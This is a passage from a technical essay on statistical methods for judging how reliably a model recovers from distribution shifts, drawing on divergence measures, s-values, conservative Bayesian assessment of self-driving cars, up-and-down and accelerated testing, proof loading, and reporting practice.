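Moving a bell curve by d standard deviations gives a divergence of d²/2. If temperature and pressure vary independently and both follow bell curves, raising either by one standard deviation gives a divergence of 0.5. The model above recovers from the rise in temperature but fails after the rise in pressure, even though the two shifts are the same size by this measure.

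The divergence depends only on the data, but the harm also depends on the model. Namkoong and colleagues trained two models on 2015 data to predict whether a person uses healthcare. The models were almost equally accurate on other data from 2015, but their accuracy differed greatly in the following years, when both faced the same shift.

The divergence can be hard to calculate for complicated inputs such as images. Analysts can instead train a classifier to tell old data from new and use its error rate e to calculate the proxy-A distance,

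2 − 4e.

A classifier that does no better than guessing has an error rate of 0.5, which gives a distance of 0. A classifier that makes no errors gives the maximum distance of 2, so the measure cannot rank shifts that are all easy to recognise.

Chou, Zeger and Huynh (2025), in *Validity in machine learning for extreme event attribution*, compared this distance with prediction errors. They used 17,910 days of Californian wildfires, and a fire grew by more than 10,000 acres on 380 of those days. Models trained on the present climate predicted how often such growth would occur in a cooler pre-industrial climate and in a much hotter one at the end of this century. Chou and colleagues tested the models on simulated data, so they knew the true probabilities.

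| Climate | Accuracy of the classifier | Proxy-A distance | Typical error in the average predicted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-industrial | 60% | 0.405 | 0.0013 |
| End of century, high emissions | 84% | 1.378 | 0.0063 |

The distance was 3.4 times larger for the hotter climate, and the error was five times larger. But two climates are not enough to establish a general relation, and these two also differ in direction. In the historical data, the error rose from 0.0008 on the coolest days to 0.0288 on the hottest, so heat itself may explain much of the difference. A cooler climate at a distance of 1.378 might have produced a smaller error.

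Chou and colleagues also found that performance before a shift predicted performance after it less well when the shift was larger. They correlated how well each model's average prediction matched present-day outcomes with its error in estimating the effect of climate change. The median correlation was 0.76 for the pre-industrial climate and 0.36 for the end of the century.

### The s-value

To calculate a distance between old and new conditions, an analyst needs data from both. The s-value requires only the old data. Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2023), in *The s-value*, base it on the smallest shift that would move a result to a chosen value, such as zero:

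s = exp(−smallest D(Q‖P) that gives the chosen value).

An s-value near 1 means that a tiny shift is enough, and an s-value of 0 means that no permitted shift is enough. If a model's performance follows a bell curve whose average is a tenth of a standard deviation above the acceptable level, the s-value for losing that margin is 0.995. With a margin of one standard deviation, the s-value is 0.61, and with two, it is 0.14. For an average like this one, s = e^(−stability), so the s-value is stability on another scale.

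An analyst can also calculate a directional s-value, which lets the distribution of only one variable change and holds its relation to everything else fixed. Gupta and Rothenhäusler did this for a 1970s American employment programme that randomly assigned 722 people to receive help or not. The programme raised later earnings by an estimated $820 on average, with a standard error of $492. They calculated how far each participant characteristic would have to shift to reduce the effect to zero. The last column below converts their s-values to divergences.

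| Characteristic | s-value | Smallest shift that removes the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Earnings in 1975 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Education | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Hispanic or not | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Black or not | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Married or not | 0 | None |
| No degree | 0 | None |

A divergence of 0.03 is the same as moving a bell curve by a quarter of a standard deviation, so a modest change in participants' ages could remove the benefit. No change in the share of married people could remove it, because the estimated effect was positive for both married and unmarried participants.

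The effect reversed between two parts of the same experiment whose participants differed in several ways: it was about +$1,637 in one part and −$848 in the other, with standard errors of about $660. When Gupta and Rothenhäusler tried to predict the effect in a new group, adjusting for age, education and earlier earnings helped about as much as adjusting for every characteristic. An operator could similarly use directional s-values to decide which inputs to monitor most closely.

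An s-value of 0 does not guarantee safety. The directional version assumes that the relation stays fixed, so it would miss a change that made the programme harmful to married people. Like stability, the s-value excludes previously impossible inputs and does not measure recovery.

### The same recoveries on another scale

Even when every shift is of the same kind, the operator has to choose a numerical scale for severity. Squaring every severity preserves their order but changes the distances between them, which can alter a forecast considerably.

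Engineers who design offshore platforms may want to forecast the height of the waves or the drag force on the structure, which is proportional to the height squared. In *Accounting for choice of measurement scale in extreme value modeling*, Wadsworth, Tawn and Jonathan (2010) analysed the same North Sea waves both ways and converted the results back to metres.

| Scale | Estimated γ | Height exceeded once in 100 years (95% interval) |
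|---|---|---|
| Height | −0.12 | 14.66 m (13.63 to 16.35) |
| Height squared | 0.11 | 16.27 m (14.51 to 18.92) |

One analysis implies that wave heights have an upper limit and the other that they have none. In theory, squaring should not turn a bounded tail into a heavy one. But the theory describes the limit of an endless record, and in a finite record, raising the data to a power k changes γ by about

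(k − 1) × (spread of the largest values / their typical size).

For squaring, k is 2, so γ rises by the whole of this ratio.

The operator's log has the same ambiguity. Earlier, we assumed that severities above 4 have a light tail (γ = 0) with a scale of 0.5. An analyst could just as easily make this assumption about the squares or the logarithms of the severities, with the scale adjusted to match at severity 4.

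| Scale with a light tail | Expected shifts at 5 or above in the log | Chance that one exposure exceeds 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Severity squared | 2.1 | 1 in 57,000 |
| Severity | 2.7 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Logarithm of severity | 3.4 | 1 in 1,300 |

The log contains three such shifts, a count consistent with all of these assumptions, but the forecasts for severity 7 differ by a factor of more than 40.

Extrapolating the recovery curve causes the same problem. With a Weibull shape of β = 1, the lower bound on R(7) was 0.78. If the operator squares the severities first and again uses β = 1, the bound is 0.66, the same as with β = 2 on the original scale. The success-run bounds at severities 4 and 5 do not change, because they depend only on the order of the severities.

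Wadsworth and colleagues recommend estimating the power along with the model's other parameters. The forecast then includes some of the uncertainty about the scale, although a log with only 20 large values contains little information about which power is right.

### Starting from a few beliefs

If conditions change, conservative Bayesian inference offers a middle course between discarding the old recoveries and counting them as if nothing had happened. An ordinary Bayesian analyst has to choose a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, even though they have no evidence for some of its details.

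In the conservative version, the analyst states only a few beliefs, considers every prior distribution that fits them, and reports the least favourable result. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) starts with the simple case of an expert who makes a claim about a software system but is not certain of it.

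Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013. Suppose engineers design a car to be 100 times safer, and checks before road testing make an assessor 90% sure it meets this target. The assessor wants to be 95% sure the car is at least as safe as a human driver.

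The least favourable prior puts the 90% exactly at the target, because these are the least safe of the cars that meet it and so the least likely to produce a clean record. It puts the other 10% just above the human rate, because a car that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest to detect. Let θ be the initial belief, ε the target rate and p the human rate. After n miles without a fatal accident, the assessor's confidence is

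θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)].

The initial odds that the car is safe are 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. The clean record therefore has to multiply the odds by 19/9, or 2.11. Since n clean miles multiply them by e^((p − ε)n),

n = ln(2.11) / (1.08 × 10⁻⁸) = 69 million miles.

| Initial belief that the car meets the target | Clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million |
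| 10% | 476 million |
| None used (success-run bound) | 275 million |

The assessor with a strong initial belief needs only a quarter as many miles as the success-run bound requires, but whatever justified the 90% has to make up for the other three quarters. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the justification could be a simple backup system that stops the car safely and that engineers can verify by established methods. No number of clean miles can show that the car is safer than its target, because the assessor has stated no belief about rates below the target.

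Suppose an operator wants to be 95% sure that the model fails on no more than 1% of shifts from the usual mix. An operator who starts out 90% sure that the failure rate is at most 0.1% would need 83 recoveries. One who starts out only 10% sure of that would need 569, and the 300 recoveries in the log would make that operator 63% sure that the model meets the 1% limit.

The least favourable prior also depends on the question, so an analyst has to find it again for each new question. Zhao and colleagues show that the least favourable prior for estimating the average failure rate can give an optimistic answer about the chance of meeting a limit.

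### Moving to a new environment

Suppose the car has driven 69 million clean miles in one city and the company wants to use it in another. Zhao and colleagues add one more belief, φ, the assessor's confidence that the car's failure rate in the new city is no higher than in the old one. The assessor still wants 95% confidence that the car is as safe as a human driver.

| Confidence that the new city is no worse (φ) | Further clean miles needed in the new city |
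|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

When φ is 80%, the least favourable prior assigns the other 20% to the possibility that the car is almost perfect in the old city and slightly too dangerous in the new one. Clean miles in the old city are not evidence against this possibility, because such a car would also drive cleanly there. By Zhao and colleagues' formula, no amount of driving in the old city brings the requirement below about 160 million miles.

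Past a certain point, further clean miles in the old city raise the requirement. Such a long clean record makes it more likely that the car is almost perfect there, which under the least favourable prior is associated with being unsafe in the new city.

The 170 million miles are also more than the 69 million needed in the first city, because the assessor had good grounds for believing that the car met its target there and has stated no such belief about the new city. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, add that belief by assuming that the assessor is 80% sure that the car meets its target in each environment and 90% sure that the new one is no worse.

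Their example is a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. Difficult situations, such as rain or poor visibility, make up 14% of driving in winter and 9% in summer. They estimate that 1,000 winter situations without a failure count for about as much as 120 in summer. Additional winter driving helps less and less because it can't show whether the car does worse in summer.

But φ is a judgement about how similar the two environments are. The figures of 14% and 9% make it plausible that summer is safer, but a confidence of 90% can't be calculated from them. The car might handle rain well and fail in low sunlight, for example. The results also depend heavily on φ, as the jump from 19 million to 170 million miles shows.

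Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues reply that assessors already make this judgement, usually by accepting all of the old evidence or none of it. Stating φ lets a critic dispute the number and see how much the result changes. This is better than leaving the assumption hidden, but it gives the assessor no better evidence for choosing the number.

Conditions are about to get worse, so the operator would find it hard to defend a belief that they will be "no worse". In the 2020 version of the method, if θ is 90% and φ is 10% or less, the confidence is zero however many recoveries are in the log. The operator would need either recoveries at severity 7 or a separate reason to believe that the model can withstand it.

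### When the log leaves out the details

The record limits how cautious conservative inference can be. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a safety monitor that either lets a self-driving car proceed or intervenes. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. They compared a log that gives the type of each failure with one that gives only the number of failures.

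The two logs support the same conclusion if there are no failures, but even one failure can make their conclusions differ enormously. Suppose the log shows that the failure was a false alarm, and the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor would never raise one. In the worst case, the false alarm then proves that this monitor is not good, and no later record can restore confidence in it.

An assessor who knows only that one failure occurred would not reach this conclusion, because a good monitor might well miss a danger. The assessor with the less detailed log is therefore more optimistic, even though both used the least favourable prior.

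The gap remains large when the assessor can rule out that the monitor is perfect. Salako and Muhammad also assumed that each type of failure has a probability of at least 10⁻¹⁵. In one case, the monitor made about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions before its first failure. If the log gave the type of failure, restoring 95% confidence then took about 10¹³ more correct decisions, roughly a thousand times as many as without that detail. To stay conservative with a less detailed log, an assessor can repeat the calculation for every possible combination of failure types and keep the lowest result.

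Logs can also be misleading because interventions change what happens next. Salako and Muhammad point out that a safe outcome after a car brakes does not show that the braking was necessary. Checking this requires reconstructing what would have happened otherwise, usually by simulation, and the result then depends on the simulator. Similarly, if the operator's staff restarted the model during each severe shift, nobody can tell from the log whether it would have recovered on its own.

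The operator has no failures to label, so this problem does not arise. But a log that omits the kind of each shift is still misleading, because the operator cannot tell whether the three recoveries at severity 5 were from temperature or pressure shifts.

### When the model changes

Replacing the model raises the same question as moving it to a new city. Zhao and colleagues use the same formula for both, so a new version needs as many miles as a new city. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the system itself for future work, and Salako and Muhammad restrict their results to periods between significant updates.

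Frequent updates make the problem worse. If the model was retrained after each of its 300 recoveries, the log covers 300 versions. Suppose the updates are independent and the operator is 99% sure that any one of them did no harm. Then the chance that none of the 300 did harm is about 5%.

A long trend of improvement does not remove this doubt. Human drivers in self-driving test cars have had to take control less and less often, but Zhao and colleagues warn against using this trend to judge safety. How often drivers take over depends on their alertness and trust as well as on the car, and drivers who trust a car more may react more slowly. One bad update can also end a trend that has lasted for years, and a forecast based on past data would not reveal this until the next failure.

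### Expanding in stages

Developers often release a system on a small scale and expand its use if nothing goes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, give this practice a mathematical basis by using conservative Bayesian inference to calculate a lower bound on the chance of getting through the next period without an accident. They limit each expansion to keep the risk acceptable, and each safe period then supports wider use in the next.

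A simple case shows why this can work. Suppose the operator is 90% sure that the model never fails under the current mix of shifts, and has no idea of its failure rate x otherwise. After n recoveries without a failure, the chance of recovering from the next N shifts is at least the smallest value, over all x, of

[0.9 + 0.1(1 − x)^(n+N)] / [0.9 + 0.1(1 − x)^n].

This minimum depends almost entirely on the ratio of N to n. Before the first shift, the minimum is 90%, so the first stage has to be small enough that the operator can accept a one-in-ten chance of failure.

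| Next shifts, after 300 recoveries | Lowest chance of recovering from all of them |
|---|---|
| 30 | 99.6% |
| 300 | 97.4% |
| 3,000 | 92.7% |

The success-run bound for the next 300 shifts was only 0.05. The difference comes from the initial belief that the model never fails, which the operator has to justify with evidence from outside the log.

These figures apply to more shifts of the same mix. The operator could also let the model face more severe shifts, at 5.5, then 6, and so on. But each step would be worse than anything in the model's record, so the 300 recoveries would not support the same figures. The operator would need a separate belief about how much the failure rate could rise at each step.

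## What evidence would make an estimated margin trustworthy?

An operator can learn more from a few failures than from hundreds of further mild recoveries. Suppose the operator runs ten contained tests at severity 6, each on a fresh copy of the model and with a different example of the shift, and three copies fail to recover. A 95% confidence interval for the failure probability runs from about 7% to 65%, so the corresponding interval for R(6) is about 0.35 to 0.93.

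That interval is wide, but it gives the recovery curve its first upper limit. If R falls as severity rises, the same limit of 0.93 applies to R(7), whereas the 300 recoveries were compatible with any value of R(7) from 0 to 1. An operator who needs R(7) to be at least 0.99 now has strong evidence that the model falls short, because a model with an R(6) of 0.99 would fail three or more tests in only about one of every 9,000 sets of ten.

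The tests also raise the 95% lower bound on R(5) from 0.368 to 0.505, because the model has now recovered from 10 of 13 exposures at severity 5 or above.

Failures even make the old recoveries more useful. Without them, the log could not help to choose the Weibull shape β, which controls how abruptly R falls. Suppose R(6) is 0.7, as in the tests. Each β then implies a value for R(7) and a probability that the model would have recovered from all 20 of the logged shifts at severity 4 or more. (As before, we treat the 17 between 4 and 5 as severity 4.)

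| Assumed β | R(7) | Chance of the 20 logged recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 0.62 | 3% |
| 4 | 0.52 | 18% |
| 8 | 0.29 | 62% |

The low values of β, which gave the highest forecasts earlier, now fit badly. If the curve fell gently enough to leave R(7) at 0.66, there would have been failures at severity 4. The data still set no upper limit on β, since an even steeper drop just before severity 6 would fit better. Ten tests at severity 7 would help to set one and would also answer the operator's question without extrapolation.

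### Finding the threshold with few tests

Testing at one severity is an inefficient way to locate a threshold. Oron (2007), in *Up-and-Down and the Percentile-Finding Problem*, calculates that estimating the failure rate at a single severity to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 trials. Spreading trials evenly over many severities wastes those far from the threshold. Sequential designs avoid this by using each outcome to choose the next severity.

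The best known is the up-and-down method, which Dixon and Mood published in 1948. Its first uses included testing explosives. It is now especially common in anaesthesia research, according to *Estimates of Dose Response using the Dixon Up-and-Down Method* (Minard, 2020). The tester raises the severity by one step after a recovery and lowers it by one after a failure. Here is a short run that starts at severity 6 and uses steps of 0.5.

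| Trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 6 | 6.5 | 6 | 6.5 | 7 | 6.5 | 6 | 6.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Recovered | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Dixon and Mood's estimate is the average severity of the failures minus half a step. The five failures average 6.5, so the model recovers about half the time at severity 6.25. Ten trials illustrate the method but are too few to rely on. Dixon and Mood recommended about 40.

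The National Bureau of Standards' *Manual on Experimental Statistics for Ordnance Engineers*, drafted in 1959, points out that the tester must learn each result immediately and be able to change the level easily. This could be a problem for an operator who gives the model a week to recover, because forty trials run one after another would take most of a year. Ten tests at a fixed severity, by contrast, can run at the same time.

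A more serious limitation is that the trials cluster around the severity where the model fails half the time, while the operator wants to know where it fails one time in a hundred. The U.S. Naval Ordnance Laboratory's *Statistical Study of Primer Sensitivity Drop-Tests* (1953) reports a similar problem with primers, small charges that set off larger ones. The laboratory ran 1,439 drop tests on one type of primer and used them all to estimate the heights at which 1%, 50% and 99% of primers fire. It then checked whether up-and-down tests of 50 to 200 trials gave the same answers. With steps of a quarter of an inch, all seven estimates of the 50% height fell within the confidence interval from the full data, but none of the seven estimates of the 1% height or the seven of the 99% height did. The laboratory advised against using the method to estimate points below 10% or above 90%.

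Even the full data left some doubt about the extremes. A curve fitted to the height and one fitted to its logarithm both matched the results well and gave a 50% height of about 2.5 inches, but they gave 1% heights of 1.47 and 1.65 inches.

Testers can aim at a higher recovery rate by changing the rule. In the k-in-a-row design, they raise the severity only after k recoveries in a row at the same level and lower it after any failure. The trials settle around the severity where moving up is as likely as moving down:

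R^k = 1 − R^k, so R = (1/2)^(1/k).

With k = 3, the target is the severity at which the model recovers 79% of the time. Oron found that this design gives more precise estimates than others with the same target. But a 99% target requires k = 69, so the tester would need 69 recoveries in a row before each increase in severity.

Christensen and Novik simulated three sequential designs and found that the confidence intervals were unreliable with only 30 trials. They recommend a sample of about 100, but they only tested targets from 10% to 90%. A design that finds the middle of the recovery curve in a few trials may need many more to find its far end.

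Another approach, continual reassessment, fits a curve after every trial and runs the next trial at the level the curve estimates is closest to the target. Fils, Kapessidou and colleagues (2023), in *A Monte Carlo simulation study*, note that statisticians have reported better precision for this method than for up-and-down designs, and suggest it may have ethical advantages for patients. Oron is more sceptical, having found that an unusual run of results can distort its estimates, so repeated experiments under identical conditions vary widely.

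### Raising severity until failure

A step-stress test raises the severity in steps until the copy being tested fails. A copy that recovers at 6 and fails at 6.5 has a tolerance between those values, so the test gives both a lower and an upper limit for each copy. Testing ten copies would give ten intervals, including those for the least tolerant copies, which matter most for safety.

As with the lumber tests, earlier steps can change the thing being tested. The National Bureau of Standards gives the example of dropping a weight on explosive powder. If the powder does not explode, the blow may have packed it more tightly, so the tester cannot reuse that sample when dropping the weight from a greater height.

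An operator can restore exact copies of a saved model, then expose some directly to severity 6 and bring others up to it in steps. If both groups fail equally often, the earlier steps probably matter little. If the stepped copies do better, their results would overstate how well the model withstands a severe shift that arrives all at once.

### When higher stress causes a different failure

Step-stress tests are one form of accelerated testing. A manufacturer that cannot wait ten years for a part to fail runs it hotter or under a heavier load, then uses a formula to convert the results to normal conditions. For failures caused by heat, the usual choice is the Arrhenius equation, in which the rate of failure is proportional to

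exp(−E / (kθ)).

Here θ is the absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant, and E is the activation energy, which measures how strongly heat speeds up a particular kind of failure. Going from 55°C to 125°C speeds up a failure by a factor of 78 if its activation energy is 0.7 electronvolts, but by a factor of only 6.5 if it is 0.3 electronvolts. A test of 1,000 hours at 125°C therefore equals almost nine years of normal use for the first kind of failure but only about nine months for the second, so a part could pass the test and still fail in its second year.

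The heat can also make the part look worse than it is by melting a plastic component that would never melt in use.

Engineers check whether the failure mechanism changes with stress by taking failed parts apart and comparing the causes of failure at each stress level. They also compare the spread of lifetimes. If heat only speeds up the same process, it shortens all lifetimes by the same factor, which leaves the Weibull shape parameter β unchanged. A different β at high stress therefore suggests a different mechanism, but an unchanged β doesn't rule one out, because two mechanisms can have the same β.

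GS and colleagues' tests of a simulated car show how an AI system's main type of failure can change as severity rises. Each figure is a share of 10,000 episodes.

| Noise in sensor readings | Failed the task | Broke safety limits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 19.5% |
| 0.05 | 70.1% | 14.6% |
| 0.10 | 80.7% | 13.8% |

Every failure without noise was a breach of the safety limits, but when noise was added, breaches became less common and most failures were incomplete tasks. Someone who tracked only breaches would conclude that noise makes this car safer, and someone who studied only the noisy episodes might fix the task failures but not the breaches that occur without noise.

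Extrapolating to severity 7 from tests at severity 9, where failures come quickly, is reasonable only if the model fails for the same reasons at both. If the copies at 9 fail because the input software rejects corrupted data, while those at 6 fail because the model retrains on its own errors, the results at 9 don't measure the second problem. The operator should therefore record the cause of each of the three failures at severity 6 as well as their number.

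### Proof loading

Engineers cannot test a bridge to failure if people still need it. They can use a proof load test instead, which shows only that the bridge can carry a chosen load. (A diagnostic test has a different purpose. In *Finite Element Model Updating-based Load Rating of Bridges with Incomplete As-Built Information* (2026), a truck of known weight crosses several bridges while sensors measure how they respond.)

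Suppose that before the test, engineers describe their uncertainty about the bridge's strength by a density f(t), and that F(t₀) is the probability that the strength is t₀ or less. If the bridge carries a load of t₀, they can rule out every strength up to t₀. The remaining probabilities must again add up to 1, so the new density is

f(t) / (1 − F(t₀)) for t above t₀, and zero below it.

*Breakdown of fiber bundles with stochastic load-redistribution* (2010) uses the same formula for the strength of fibres that already bear a load.

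For example, let the strength follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 tonnes and a standard deviation of 20, and let the proof load be 70 tonnes.

| Later load | Chance of failure before the test | Chance after the bridge carries 70 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 70 tonnes | 6.7% | 0% |
| 80 tonnes | 15.9% | 9.8% |
| 100 tonnes | 50.0% | 46.4% |

The benefit shrinks quickly above the proof load. Unlike the zero for 70 tonnes, the figures for 80 and 100 tonnes depend on the assumed bell curve.

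This works for a bridge because its strength barely changes from day to day, apart from slow deterioration that inspectors can look for. Engineers can also use design calculations and material tests to justify the form of f.

A model's tolerance may change from one occasion to the next. Suppose it falls below severity 5 on 10% of occasions, independently each time. A recovery at severity 5 today shows that the tolerance was at least 5 today, but the chance of failure at that severity tomorrow is still 10%.

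In the ten contained tests at severity 6, seven copies of the operator's model recovered and three failed. If the model had one fixed tolerance on this scale, all ten copies would have had the same outcome, so either its tolerance varies or the scale misses something important about the shifts. In both cases, the operator cannot assume that a model that recovered at severity 5 will always recover from shifts up to that severity.

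### Searching for the worst plausible shift

The operator's ten tests may have missed the most damaging shifts of severity 6. Researchers have developed ways to search for such shifts using only data the developers already have.

Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, begin by asking the analyst which features of the data may change and which must stay the same. For a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, an analyst might let doctors' habits in ordering laboratory tests change while keeping the mix of patients fixed. The method then has three steps:

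1. Use the existing data to predict the model's average error for each combination of patient type and test order.
2. Within each patient type, keep a chosen share of the cases, such as 39%, where the predicted error is highest.
3. Calculate the model's error on the cases that remain, with a correction for mistakes in the first two steps.

Taking the same share from every patient type leaves the mix of patients unchanged. The share of cases kept sets the size of the shift. If 39% are kept, no kind of case can become more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6, times as common as before.

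Subbaswamy and colleagues checked this on a second hospital with a similar mix of patients. Doctors at the first hospital ordered the test for 11% of patients, and doctors at the second ordered it for 23%. In the first hospital's data, the worst 39% of cases also had a test rate of 23%. The model's estimated accuracy on those cases roughly matched its actual accuracy at the second hospital. This is encouraging, but it is a single comparison, the drop in accuracy was small, and the researchers used the second hospital's test rate to choose the 39%.

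The choice of share can produce absurd results. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) gives a simple example in which the worst 20% of cases correspond to a hospital where doctors test every healthy patient and no sick ones. The paper instead limits how far the odds of each feature can change, then uses an approximation to find the most harmful combination of small changes.

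One test of this search used a classifier that guesses gender from computer-generated faces. The search changed how often features such as baldness and lipstick appeared with each age and gender, which cut accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4%. All 400 randomly drawn shifts of the same size did less damage, so the operator's 300 logged shifts may also have missed the worst ones of their size. When shifts could be four times as large, the search found an average drop of 23 percentage points.

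Like stability and the s-value, these searches do not measure recovery, and they cannot cover inputs missing from the existing data. Subbaswamy and colleagues note that emergency department data cannot show how a model would perform in intensive care, where some events never seen in an emergency department occur. Thams and colleagues warn that a good result can create false confidence if the analyst leaves out a change that later happens. The operator can best use such a search to choose shifts for the contained tests, which is one way to help those tests distinguish a fragile model from a robust one.

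### When failure costs too much

Contained tests take computing and staff time, and a claim that R(7) is at least 0.9 would again need 29 of them without a failure. Before running them, the operator should consider the test results at severity 6. If R(6) is about 0.7, the chance of 29 recoveries in a row at severity 7 is at most 1 in 30,000, and the time would be better spent on improving the model or keeping severe shifts away from it.

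Some systems cannot be tested to failure. A hospital, for example, cannot let a diagnostic model fail on real patients to find its limit, and a simulator may leave out what makes the real setting difficult.

Cancer researchers face this problem when they look for the highest safe dose of a drug. *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer* describes the common 3 + 3 design, which approaches the limit from below. Three patients receive a dose. If none has a serious reaction, the next group gets a higher dose. If two or more have one, the trial stops. If exactly one patient has a serious reaction, three more receive the same dose, and the dose can increase only if none of them has one.

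This rule limits the harm but provides weak evidence. A dose that causes serious reactions in 10% of patients passes 91% of the time, and one that causes them in 30% still passes 49% of the time. An operator who raised severity by the same rule would have about an even chance of moving past a level where the model fails 30% of the time.

The operator can also stop each test at an early warning point, such as a performance drop of 0.5, before any harm occurs. This measures the severity at which the model reaches that point. To turn that severity into a tolerance, the operator must again assume that the same mechanism operates all the way to a drop of 1.

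If neither a realistic copy nor a safe stopping point exists, the operator has no bound at severity 7. Staged deployment can then limit the damage from being wrong, and a simple backup that takes over before severity 7 may be easier to verify than the model.

### What to report

A reader can judge a margin only if the operator reports how it was estimated. The right-hand column shows what the operator might write, using a made-up rule for recovery.

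| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| All exposures | 300 in use, all recoveries; 10 contained tests, 7 recoveries and 3 failures. The software opens an entry when a shift begins. |
| Their severities | 280 below 4, 17 from 4 to below 5, 3 at 5 and 10 at 6, with the scale and the kind of each shift |
| Rule for counting a recovery | Accuracy back above 90% within an hour, with no help from staff; fixed before the first test |
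| Largest severity tested | 5 in use and 6 in contained tests |
| Assumption behind any number beyond it | R(7) is at most 0.93 if R falls as severity rises. An estimate of 0.52 also assumes that R(6) is 0.7 and that the curve is a Weibull with β = 4. |

The first item should cover every version of the model and any shift with an unknown outcome. The second should include the test procedure, because the choice of levels can determine the result. Christensen and Novik tested the explosive PETN twice under the same United Nations procedure, which lets the tester choose whether to include intermediate friction loads. PETN had a limit of 80 newtons and counted as insensitive with the standard loads, but its limit fell to 48 newtons and it counted as sensitive when they included all the intermediate loads.

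Every estimate also needs a confidence interval. The U.S. Naval Ordnance Laboratory made this a general rule in 1953, because without one the recipient can't tell how far to rely on the number. An R(6) of 0.7 could come from seven recoveries in ten tests or 700 in 1,000. The interval runs from 0.35 to 0.93 with ten tests and from about 0.67 to 0.73 with 1,000.

Operators are most likely to omit the last item, although it can change the answer more than any other. A reader who sees just "R(7) = 0.52" can only accept or reject the estimate. If the operator also reports the assumed β of 4, the reader can recalculate with β = 8, which fits the logged recoveries better, and get 0.29.
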